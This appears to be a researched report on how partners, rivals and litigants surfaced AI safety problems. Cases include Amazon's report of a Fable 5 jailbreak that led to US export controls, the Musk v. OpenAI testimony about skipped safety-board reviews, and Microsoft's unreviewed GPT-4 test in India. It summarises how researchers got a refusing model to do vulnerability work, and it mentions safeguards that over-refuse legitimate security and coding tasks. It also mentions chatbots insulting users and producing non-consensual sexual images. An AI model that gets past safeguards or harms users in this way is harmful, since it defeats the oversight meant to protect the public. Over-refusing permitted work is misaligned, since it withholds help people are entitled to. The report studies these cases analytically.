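Amazon's public statement fits the second version better but does not confirm it. A spokesperson told several news organisations that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that Amazon does not share the details. The company did not confirm that it had tested Fable 5 or talked to officials about it. In July, after Congress had taken up the matter, Amazon did not respond to questions from S&P Global (2026).

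Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Arab News, describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. Neither report names the others. They may have tested Fable 5 themselves, or they may have been passing on what they had heard about Amazon's result, in which case their calls added no evidence to Amazon's. Some of them may have been Anthropic's competitors. Without their names, an outsider can't tell how much weight their calls deserved.

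According to the same sources familiar with Amazon, Jassy stressed to Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the most advanced models, including those from other developers, but the order that followed applied only to Anthropic.

### What else moved the officials

Amazon's call reached officials who were already worried about Mythos. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. This suggests that some officials wanted controls anyway and that the jailbreak gave them an opportunity. Because the pressure came before Amazon's finding, it doesn't confirm that the finding was serious.

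Foreign access to Mythos was one source of the worry. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that were to receive the model, many of them overseas, and the administration had approved the list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company soon after the government asked. Other reports identified the company as SK Telecom, and SK denied any link with China.

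The news outlet Semafor reported a more alarming claim from unnamed sources, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. If true, this would make the hurry much easier to defend. But Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company.

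Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon. Earlier in 2026 it had refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In response, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic is contesting in court. Fortune (2026) reports that two days after the Fable order, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth posted that every passing day proved the break with Anthropic had been right.

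David Sacks, a White House AI adviser who had clashed with Anthropic before, wrote that the order was not connected to those disputes, according to Tom's Hardware. He added that the administration valued Anthropic's technology and thought the issue should be easy to resolve. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours tighter rules on AI, pointed to the administration's open hostility to Anthropic and questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were really behind the decision, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

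In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the model's risks. He declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. When a member pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

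Kessler had an interest in giving this answer, because an order based on one executive's remark would look careless and might be harder to defend in court. The timing also gives some reason to doubt it. The order came about a day after Jassy's call, and the government had raised no objection to a release it knew was coming. Perhaps an evaluation was already under way and Amazon's report settled the matter. This is hard to determine, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, because Commerce seems to have acted through a private letter telling the company that it needed an export licence. Commerce does not publish such letters. It usually sends them because a particular foreign customer may be linked to weapons of mass destruction, and it had never used one so broadly.

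### How accurate the warning was

Katie Moussouris, the head of the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, was one of the few people outside the companies and the government who had read Amazon's report while the order was in force. She helped to write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers tested Anthropic's models on open-source software with publicly catalogued flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 at first refused to look for security problems. The researchers got round the refusal, but needed several manual steps to turn its answers into working test scripts. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that they reported no new flaws in real software (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

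Fable 5 refused a task and then did much the same task when the researchers approached it differently, so Amazon was right that the safeguard had failed. Moussouris argued that this was not really a bypass, because people who defend computer systems need exactly this kind of help. She seems to confuse whether the safeguard failed with whether it should have covered such a task, and her argument is much stronger on the second question.

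She also predicted that Anthropic could not fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was about half right. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but the company admits that the classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often.

Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do the same things. It found in tests that three less capable models, including one each from OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tried, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce that code. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed none of the abilities that distinguished Mythos from other models.

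Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but anyone with the report and access to the other models could check the claim by repeating the comparison, since Anthropic published the models' names. Its account did change slightly. On June 12, Anthropic mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", which was true but left out the exploit code, the most worrying item in the report. It mentioned the exploit code on June 30, after the government had agreed to lift the controls.

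On June 15 dozens of cybersecurity specialists, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that OpenAI's Daybreak offered similar abilities and remained on sale. They also wrote that Fable 5's safeguards were so sensitive that security workers joked about them on launch day. The signatories used these models daily, so the letter is decent evidence about what other models can do. It is weaker evidence about Amazon's report, which, according to Moussouris, her fellow signatories had not read. She got her copy from Anthropic, so public opinion about the report rested heavily on one reader whom the accused company had chosen. She has a reputation to protect and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so there is no reason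 to think she slanted her account, but nobody picked by Amazon or the government published a competing account.

The government's side focused more on Anthropic's attitude than on the technical content. Nolan reports Sacks's account that a "highly credible" partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that officials acted reluctantly after he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the order would never have happened if the company had paused access or started on a fix. An administration official said another reason for singling out Anthropic was that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos.

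That last argument has some merit. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from it. An official who heard that researchers had bypassed them in two days might reasonably have wondered what other requests would get through. But a narrow jailbreak shows only that one kind of request gets past the classifiers. Requests that would release the most dangerous abilities may still fail. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by June 30. A second researcher had claimed a jailbreak within days of the launch, but the open letter's signatories thought that neither report showed any unusual hacking ability.

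CAISI's tests might have settled the argument. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, published on the day the dispute ended, so it deserves some caution. But if it is accurate, the body Kessler named as the government's assessor thought highly of the safeguards that had supposedly made the order necessary.

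### A scale for rating jailbreaks

During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores. The table applies these criteria to Amazon's finding.

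| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can do things that existing tools and models would not let them do | Zero on Anthropic's evidence, since weaker models did the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | More than one flaw, but a narrow kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | Little effort turns the technique into an attack | Fairly low, because people had to do several steps by hand |
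| Discoverability | Attackers can easily get hold of the technique | Arguable: Amazon kept it confidential, but the idea was simple |

A zero for capability gain ends the scoring regardless of the other three results, so Amazon's finding would be CJS-0. The US government forced a company to withdraw its best model over a finding that this scale would place in the "Informational" band.

That result depends almost entirely on the first row, and the evidence for that row comes mainly from Anthropic. A reviewer who thought Fable 5 had done the work noticeably better than the weaker models could give a point on that row, and the other three scores would then count. Reviewers may also raise a rating, but not lower it, for instance when a jailbreak exploits a basic ability that would take a long time to patch. Moussouris had made nearly the same point about this jailbreak in arguing for leaving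 it alone.

The scale also counts only the danger that a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already get. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense for deciding whether to withdraw one company's model, since attackers would just switch to another. It is less helpful for judging a danger that all the leading models share, because each model would score zero on the grounds that attackers could use the others. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about this shared danger.

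### A channel that worked, or an overreaction

There is a good case that the channel worked. A company with billions of dollars at risk found a real gap in a safeguard and told the developer. Officials knew within two days of the release, well inside California's deadline for reporting an ordinary critical incident. The claim was specific enough for others to check, and it proved correct. Anthropic then closed the gap. It might not have done so without pressure, because on June 12 its officials told the administration that the jailbreak did not reveal any flaw in Fable 5's safety systems.

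The case against is that the repair probably made very little difference to attackers, because much weaker models would still do, for anybody who asked, what Fable 5 no longer would. Meanwhile, the order took the model away from what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people, including defenders who were using it to repair software. It also shut out users in allied countries and some of Anthropic's own researchers.

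The second reading seems closer to the truth, although the fault lies mostly with what officials did after they got the warning. The decisive question was whether other models could do the same thing, and it did not take weeks to answer. Anthropic says it had checked other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, by the evening of June 12. CAISI could presumably have run a similar comparison over a weekend. Waiting would have carried some risk if a hostile group was using the jailbreak, but nobody has produced public evidence of that.

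The episode is also weaker evidence for the value of insiders than it first appears, because Fable 5 was on public sale and Amazon did not need its contracts or its shares to find the jailbreak. Its place in Glasswing did let it run the same tests on Mythos, which an ordinary customer could not have done. Its other advantages were skilled staff and a chief executive who was already in contact with the White House. Amazon's standing got the warning heard quickly, whereas an independent researcher with the same result would probably have waited much longer. That standing may also have led officials to think the finding was more significant than it was.

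Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. Partners might also become less open, since a cloud company now knows that if it mentions a modest flaw to an official, it could lose a product it resells by the following night. Some of Anthropic's later promises would make warnings from partners less important. It said it would give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and would notify officials when it identified significant jailbreaks. However, Anthropic would still decide which jailbreaks were significant, and it did not consider this one significant.

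## Musk v. OpenAI: what a rival's lawsuit put on the record

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought information out years late, whereas Amazon's warning reached officials within two days. But the people who supplied information in the lawsuit spoke under oath, which Amazon's warning did not require, and opposing lawyers could question them.

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and was its biggest early backer. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Musk testified that he gave it roughly $38 million in donations and office rent, after pledging $1 billion. In 2017 he sought control of a planned for-profit arm, but his co-founders refused. He left the board in 2018 and in 2023 started a competitor, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. Musk was therefore a former insider whose own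 knowledge of OpenAI was long out of date, and a rival with an obvious reason to damage it.

### What Musk claimed

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then dropped that case and filed a new one in federal court in August. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* lists the two claims that remained when the trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Musk alleged breach of charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI's leaders had misused money he gave for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment. He wanted the court to remove Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, undo the company's conversion to a for-profit, and make OpenAI and its investor Microsoft pay as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI (2026) noted in a court filing that Microsoft was a defendant only on a claim that it had helped breach the trust.

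Although neither claim was directly about safety, evidence of skipped safety procedures could help show that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its stated mission of developing AI safely for everyone's benefit. Musk's lawyers also spent a lot of time on the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back five days later. They focused on this episode because the people who fired him had called him dishonest.

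The Standard, which carried a Reuters report of the trial, pointed out that Musk could benefit by holding back a competitor. OpenAI argued this more forcefully when it countersued in April 2025. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2024) that the original claims would probably fail but that winning might not be Musk's aim, since he was getting his own story on the record. If Chander was right, Musk had a reason to publicise damaging material whether or not it helped his case.

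Musk also had a reason to drop the suit if OpenAI offered him enough. Days before the trial, he tried to settle with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. A settlement would have cancelled the trial, and the public would have had no say in it.

### How a lawsuit extracts information

In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before trial, in sessions called depositions. A witness who knowingly lies about something important risks prosecution for perjury. Reporters cannot compel documents or testimony, so they depend on people who choose to talk, many of whom will do so only if they are not named.

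Most of the key figures in Altman's removal gave depositions in 2025. Thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of those depositions, became public a few months before the trial (TechYes, 2026).

These powers have limits, and several came up on October 1, 2025, when lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirmed that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but his lawyer told him not to say how much it was worth. Musk's lawyers also complained that they had never received a memo he had written about Brockman, and his lawyer replied that they had never asked for it. Parties to a lawsuit have to know what to ask for, which is a milder form of the problem regulators have with models they have never heard of.

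Most of the evidence made public in the lawsuit was not about safety. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* calls a 2017 entry in Brockman's journal the most damaging evidence against OpenAI, and that entry was about the company's commitment to staying a nonprofit. Other exhibits included receipts for Tesla cars and correspondence with video game designers.

### Murati and the deployment safety board

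The most specific safety evidence came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in a recorded deposition played in court on May 6. It concerned the *deployment safety board*, the internal body that reviewed OpenAI's models before release. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. She then checked with Jason Kwon, the company's general counsel. *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (Shopifreaks, 2026) quotes her as saying that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing". When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered no.

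Murati had first-hand knowledge of both conversations, but she established only that Altman told her one thing about the lawyers' view and Kwon, the top lawyer, told her another. Altman may have lied, misunderstood Kwon, or heard what he wanted to hear. Murati thought his statement was untrue, but she could not observe what he believed when he made it.

Even if Altman's statement was false, GPT-4 Turbo may still have gone through the review. Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, maintained that it had not. Piedmont Exedra reports that he asked an expert witness to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review, but this was a claim Molo had to prove, not evidence.

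Murati has since co-founded her own AI company, so she could gain from OpenAI's embarrassment. But some of her evidence helped Altman. She said that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the board to give a fuller justification for firing him, and that the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". A witness who only wanted to hurt OpenAI would probably have been less willing to say this.

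### Sutskever's memo

In 2023 Sutskever sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", the deployment safety board. He testified that the directors had asked him to collect supporting screenshots. He was worried about leaks, so he sent the memo in a form that would disappear. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. Sutskever wanted the board to fire Altman. He had been considering it for at least a year, and waiting until most of the directors were no longer obviously friendly to Altman.

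Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Sutskever how he knew what was in the memo. Most or all of its screenshots had come from Murati, including every one in the section on the safety board. He had not asked Kwon about the incident. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said.

Other parts had passed through more people before reaching Sutskever. He wrote that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. He got this from Murati, who had got it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he never checked with Lightcap. Murati also told him that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman, and he didn't ask Brockman about it. When Eddy asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said that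 it hadn't occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati.

Some of the memo was first-hand, such as Sutskever's claim that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever had also suggested several people for the directors to speak to, but he didn't know whether they did. By 2025 he had come to think of second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". He also thought the board had rushed the process because its members were inexperienced.

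Sutskever's memo repeated what Murati had told him about the safety board incident, so the memo and her testimony count as one source. The Next Web counted five witnesses who described Altman as dishonest, and how much weight that count deserves depends on how many of them were relying on Murati.

Sutskever had conflicting interests. He founded a competing company, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024, but he still had a stake in OpenAI that had grown since he left. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His admissions about the memo were convenient for OpenAI, which is some reason for caution. But they also made him look careless, and Murati or Kwon could have contradicted him if they were false.

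### What the directors and a safety researcher added

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were two of the directors who fired Altman. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the firing had no single cause. She described a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley said that the board had real doubts that it could trust what he told it, and that it was hearing of a "toxic culture" in which other people copied his dishonesty. Both directors knew first-hand what Altman had told the board, but they had learned about the culture among staff largely from other people.

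Little of this was new. Toner had said much the same on a podcast two years earlier, including that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). At the trial, Shivon Zilis, another former director, said that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about that release. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her account alone would be weak evidence. But Toner has no such tie to Musk, and both women were on the board at the time, so their agreement on this point is fairly convincing.

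OpenAI's lawyers suggested that Toner had an interest too. They asked Sutskever about her October 2023 article, which he remembered as praising Anthropic, and about the board's talks with Anthropic just after it fired Altman. Sutskever recalled a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, but did not know which side had suggested it. He thought Toner was the director who most favoured it. She may have been biased towards a competitor, but it is equally possible that she thought Anthropic was safer, which would explain her views of both the merger and Altman.

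Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks). She testified that the company became more focused on products and less on research while she was there. When OpenAI dissolved her team in late 2024, she saw no other job there that would let her do the work she wanted, and left. She saw all this firsthand, but the team's closure was public knowledge at the time.

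The table gives the disclosure lag for each item. Where an event's exact date is unclear, the count starts in November 2023, when the board fired Altman.

| Information | How witnesses knew | Lag to first public account | Lag to testimony at trial | New in the lawsuit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman wrongly told Murati that a model could skip the safety board | Murati first-hand; Sutskever second-hand | At most about 24 months | 30 months | Murati's sworn account was |
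| The board did not know in advance about ChatGPT's release | Toner and Zilis, first-hand | 18 months | 41 months | No |
| Directors could not trust what Altman told them | Toner and McCauley, mostly first-hand | 6 months for a detailed account | 30 months | Some details |
| Sutskever's memo, and where its contents came from | Sutskever first-hand about writing it; much of the content second-hand | About 24 months for his own account | 30 months | His admissions about its sources were |
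| OpenAI closed its AGI readiness team | Campbell, first-hand | Close to zero | About 18 months | No |

The 24 months for the safety board end in early November 2025, when *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (Sun, 2025) described Sutskever's testimony. The press had already reported similar information. In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal published an extract from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises the extract as saying that Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Fortune (2025) reported, a year before the trial, that Murati had told staff she was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI".

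So the lawsuit revealed little new about safety. It mainly added names, sworn testimony and documents to stories already circulating in podcasts, books and anonymous accounts. Officials can do more with a sworn statement than with a quotation from an unnamed source. But a regulator who had waited for the trial would not have heard about a 2023 incident until the spring of 2026.

### What cross-examination did to the claims

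At a trial, each side can cross-examine the other's witnesses. This is close to the arrangement recommended in cheap talk theory, in which two experts with opposite biases can rebut each other.

Musk's lawyers called Campbell to describe OpenAI's drift away from safety. OpenAI's lawyers then got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. This didn't contradict her earlier testimony, since a company can get worse and still be better than its competitor, but Musk's side had little reason to bring up the comparison. The word "speculative" matters because she had worked at OpenAI and was judging xAI from outside.

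Molo had asked his expert David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, about GPT-4 Turbo. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion assumed that Molo's facts were right, and he did not know whether they were. By then, Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000 for his work. All of this came out in open court, whereas readers of an anonymous leak seldom learn what the source was paid or told to assume.

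Musk had argued that only people free of the need to make money could build such AI safely. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that he then had to acknowledge that xAI is a for-profit company. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Grok's training material had included racist and sexist content, and Musk replied that reading such things does not make a person racist or sexist. Savitt also asked what Musk knew about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a developer's report on a model's safety tests. Musk answered, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" Although he was suing OpenAI for abandoning safety, he showed little sign of having read what it publishes on the subject.

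Savitt also asked whether xAI had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models, and Musk said "partly". The admission concerned business more than safety, but a company would hardly have volunteered it. A rival that sues has to answer questions too, unlike someone who tips off a reporter anonymously.

Cross-examination also had gaps. Axios noted that in the first days of the trial nobody had mentioned Grok's record of generating sexual images of adults without their consent and explicit images of children. OpenAI's lawyers may have been saving the subject for later or, as Axios suggested, avoiding it because the law on chatbot output is so unsettled. A developer with its own chatbots could have good reason to avoid that question. That would fit the prediction that rivals stay quiet about problems they share, although one trial is weak evidence for it.

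Witnesses can also say they don't remember. A person quoted by The Ringer (2026) counted between 150 and 200 answers like "I don't recall", nearly all from Musk's side. A false denial can lead to a perjury charge if documents contradict it, but it is very hard to prove that a witness remembers something.

Statements from people who never take the stand are not tested this way. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in the case, accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Fortune (2025) highlighted a three-page declaration by one of them, the researcher Todor Markov, who called Altman "a person of low integrity". Markov had since joined Anthropic, and a lawyer for OpenAI would surely have asked him about that in front of a jury.

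Altman answered the attacks on his character in general terms, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* concluded that neither side had given a reassuring account of how AI companies govern themselves.

### The verdict

Before the case went to the jury, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said it "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. This finding did not require them to say whether they believed Murati, Toner or Altman. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed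 the claims against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. She said so much evidence supported the finding that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot".

Musk had to sue within three years of learning about the harm he alleged. He testified that he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2022. But in 2019 OpenAI had publicly created a for-profit subsidiary and taken $1 billion from Microsoft. The Ringer also notes that old emails and tweets suggested Musk had felt betrayed long before his deadline.

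The Decoder (2026) reports that the verdict form shows answers only to questions about timing. The verdict therefore neither supports nor refutes the accusation that Altman misled Murati or the board, and it doesn't prove that the safety testimony was false.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. There was no sign of a ruling by early December. To win, he would have to persuade the court to overturn a finding of fact about what he knew and when, which appeals courts seldom do. Even then, the appeal would concern whether he sued in time, not what happened at the safety board. MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) describes a separate appeal about whether OpenAI poached engineers from xAI to get its trade secrets.

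### Whether officials used the testimony

No regulator or legislator appears to have acted publicly on the safety testimony. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the clearest power over OpenAI's charitable mission, and they had finished reviewing its restructuring by October 2025, just before Sutskever's deposition became public. In April 2025, California's attorney general had declined to join Musk's suit.

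The timing and the content each explain part of this. An official could follow up Murati's evidence by asking OpenAI for the safety board's records on GPT-4 Turbo and asking Kwon what he had told Altman. But the answers would show only how the company handled one model in 2023. When TechCrunch asked about its present approach to aligning artificial general intelligence, OpenAI declined to comment.

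## Microsoft as OpenAI's partner and investor

Microsoft was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, so its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had to describe under oath how closely it worked with OpenAI. He testified that Microsoft had invested $13 billion over three rounds in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and had built custom supercomputers for OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reports that in return Microsoft got a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and a say in "major decisions" that affected its use of the technology.

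Few outsiders were better placed than Microsoft to notice a safety problem at OpenAI. But exposing one would have cost Microsoft money, because it collected cloud fees from OpenAI, took a share of its profits and owned part of it. In theory, such a partner should mostly keep quiet. Microsoft had another reason to keep quiet about the partnership's best-documented lapse, because Microsoft was responsible for it.

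The contracts also gave Microsoft an interest in how people described OpenAI's models. Under the early agreements, Microsoft had no rights to technology that OpenAI developed after reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), so it stood to gain if people agreed that AGI was still a long way off. A restructuring in 2025 extended Microsoft's rights to include technology developed after AGI.

### The GPT-4 test in India

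In 2022 Microsoft was testing a chatbot, code-named Sydney, for its Bing search engine. Some users in India saw output that came partly from an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The companies' joint deployment safety board had not reviewed this version.

The testers noticed the chatbot's behaviour first. According to Semafor, one wrote on a Microsoft forum that the chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed", and another wanted Microsoft to remove it or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied did not seem to know which product they meant. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* dates a complaint from India to November 23, 2022.

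These posts were public but attracted little attention until February 2023, when Microsoft launched the new Bing to a limited group and the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Fortune (2023) and other outlets then revisited the Indian complaints. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, had just written that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

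Microsoft also told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. That may well be accurate about 2020, but a reader in February 2023 would probably have concluded that the Indian testers had only used models older than the one behind the new Bing.

Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* summarises a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing. So OpenAI raised its concerns privately, and the public learned of them months later through the press. The story makes OpenAI look like the more careful company, which is a reason to treat it with some caution.

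That October, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) sent the government a description of its safety practices. Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had established the safety board's processes in 2021 and had used them on several advanced models, including GPT-4. This was true, since GPT-4 was eventually reviewed, but officials could not have learned from that sentence that Microsoft had let members of the public use an early version first.

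### A denial and a reversal

The missing review became public in June 2024, when Roose (2024) reported Daniel Kokotajlo's account of it in The New York Times. Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval for the Indian test, which he had heard second-hand. He also said that the board found out from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. He had left OpenAI that April and was campaigning for stronger whistleblower protection, so the story helped his cause.

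Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article came out, Shaw changed his answer and said that Bing had run "a small flight", meaning a limited trial on live users, that included results from an early version of GPT-4. He also confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand, but said the board approved it later.

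It is unclear whether the first answer was a lie. Shaw may have asked the wrong team, and he attributed the correction to "more research". But the safety board belonged to both companies, so some people at Microsoft presumably knew what had happened. Shaw had also said that a "predecessor" of the board approved the launch in early 2023, although Microsoft had told the British government that the board's processes dated from 2021. This may only be a difference in names, but it leaves outsiders unsure which body was responsible for what.

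Microsoft's denial did some damage to Kokotajlo's credibility before the company reversed it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published on the day of the article, called the Indian test Kokotajlo's only specific complaint, noted that Microsoft denied it, and warned readers hoping for dramatic allegations that they would be disappointed. NZ Herald republished the first version of the article, which has the denial but not the reversal. Someone who read only that copy would think Microsoft still disputed Kokotajlo's claim.

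Kokotajlo's claim held up largely because it was specific. He named a country, a product, a year and a model, so Microsoft could check its own records, and former colleagues could contradict the company if it answered wrongly. Microsoft could have dismissed a general charge of recklessness much more easily. Kokotajlo's information was correct even though it was second-hand. The episode is therefore a useful contrast to Sutskever's memo about Altman, which relied on second-hand reports that Sutskever had never checked.

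OpenAI's directors were also slow to learn that Microsoft had run the test without approval. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman never told them. Windows Central, describing the same Wall Street Journal account, calls the test a major breach of confidence.

The test came up again at the Musk trial on May 7, 2026. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, the former AGI readiness researcher, used it as an example of OpenAI's drift from research towards products. Campbell had worked at OpenAI since 2021, so she was there at the time of the test but may not have witnessed it. Whether she had hardly mattered by then, because Microsoft had admitted the main facts two years earlier.

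The table counts the disclosure lag from the complaint of November 23, 2022.

| What came out | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot had insulted testers in India | February 2023 | 3 months |
| The test used GPT-4 and had no prior review | June 2024 | 18 months |
| A witness described the test under oath | May 2026 | 41 months |

The starting date is uncertain. Microsoft had tested older models in India as well, so the person who complained may not have been talking to GPT-4. Kokotajlo said only that the test took place in 2022, so the June 2024 article appeared between 17 and 29 months later.

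The skipped review was more important than the chatbot's insults, which were a minor harm. There is no evidence that the test hurt anyone seriously. The safety board was supposed to check both companies, yet one of them bypassed it and, according to Kokotajlo, faced no consequences. Officials deciding in 2023 how much to trust voluntary safety procedures would have wanted to know that.

Amazon, by contrast, took its finding about Fable 5 to officials within two days of the model's release. Each company had billions of dollars invested in its partner, so the size of the stake does not explain the difference. Amazon was reporting a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards, whereas Microsoft would have had to report its own mistake. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a regulator should ask whether a partner would have to admit a mistake of its own, as well as how much money it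 has at risk.

### Shane Jones and DALL-E 3

Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, raised concerns about Copilot Designer, which was already on the market. The product uses OpenAI's image model DALL-E 3 to make images from written requests. Capital Brief reports that in December 2023 Jones discovered he could get around some of the safeguards against harmful images.

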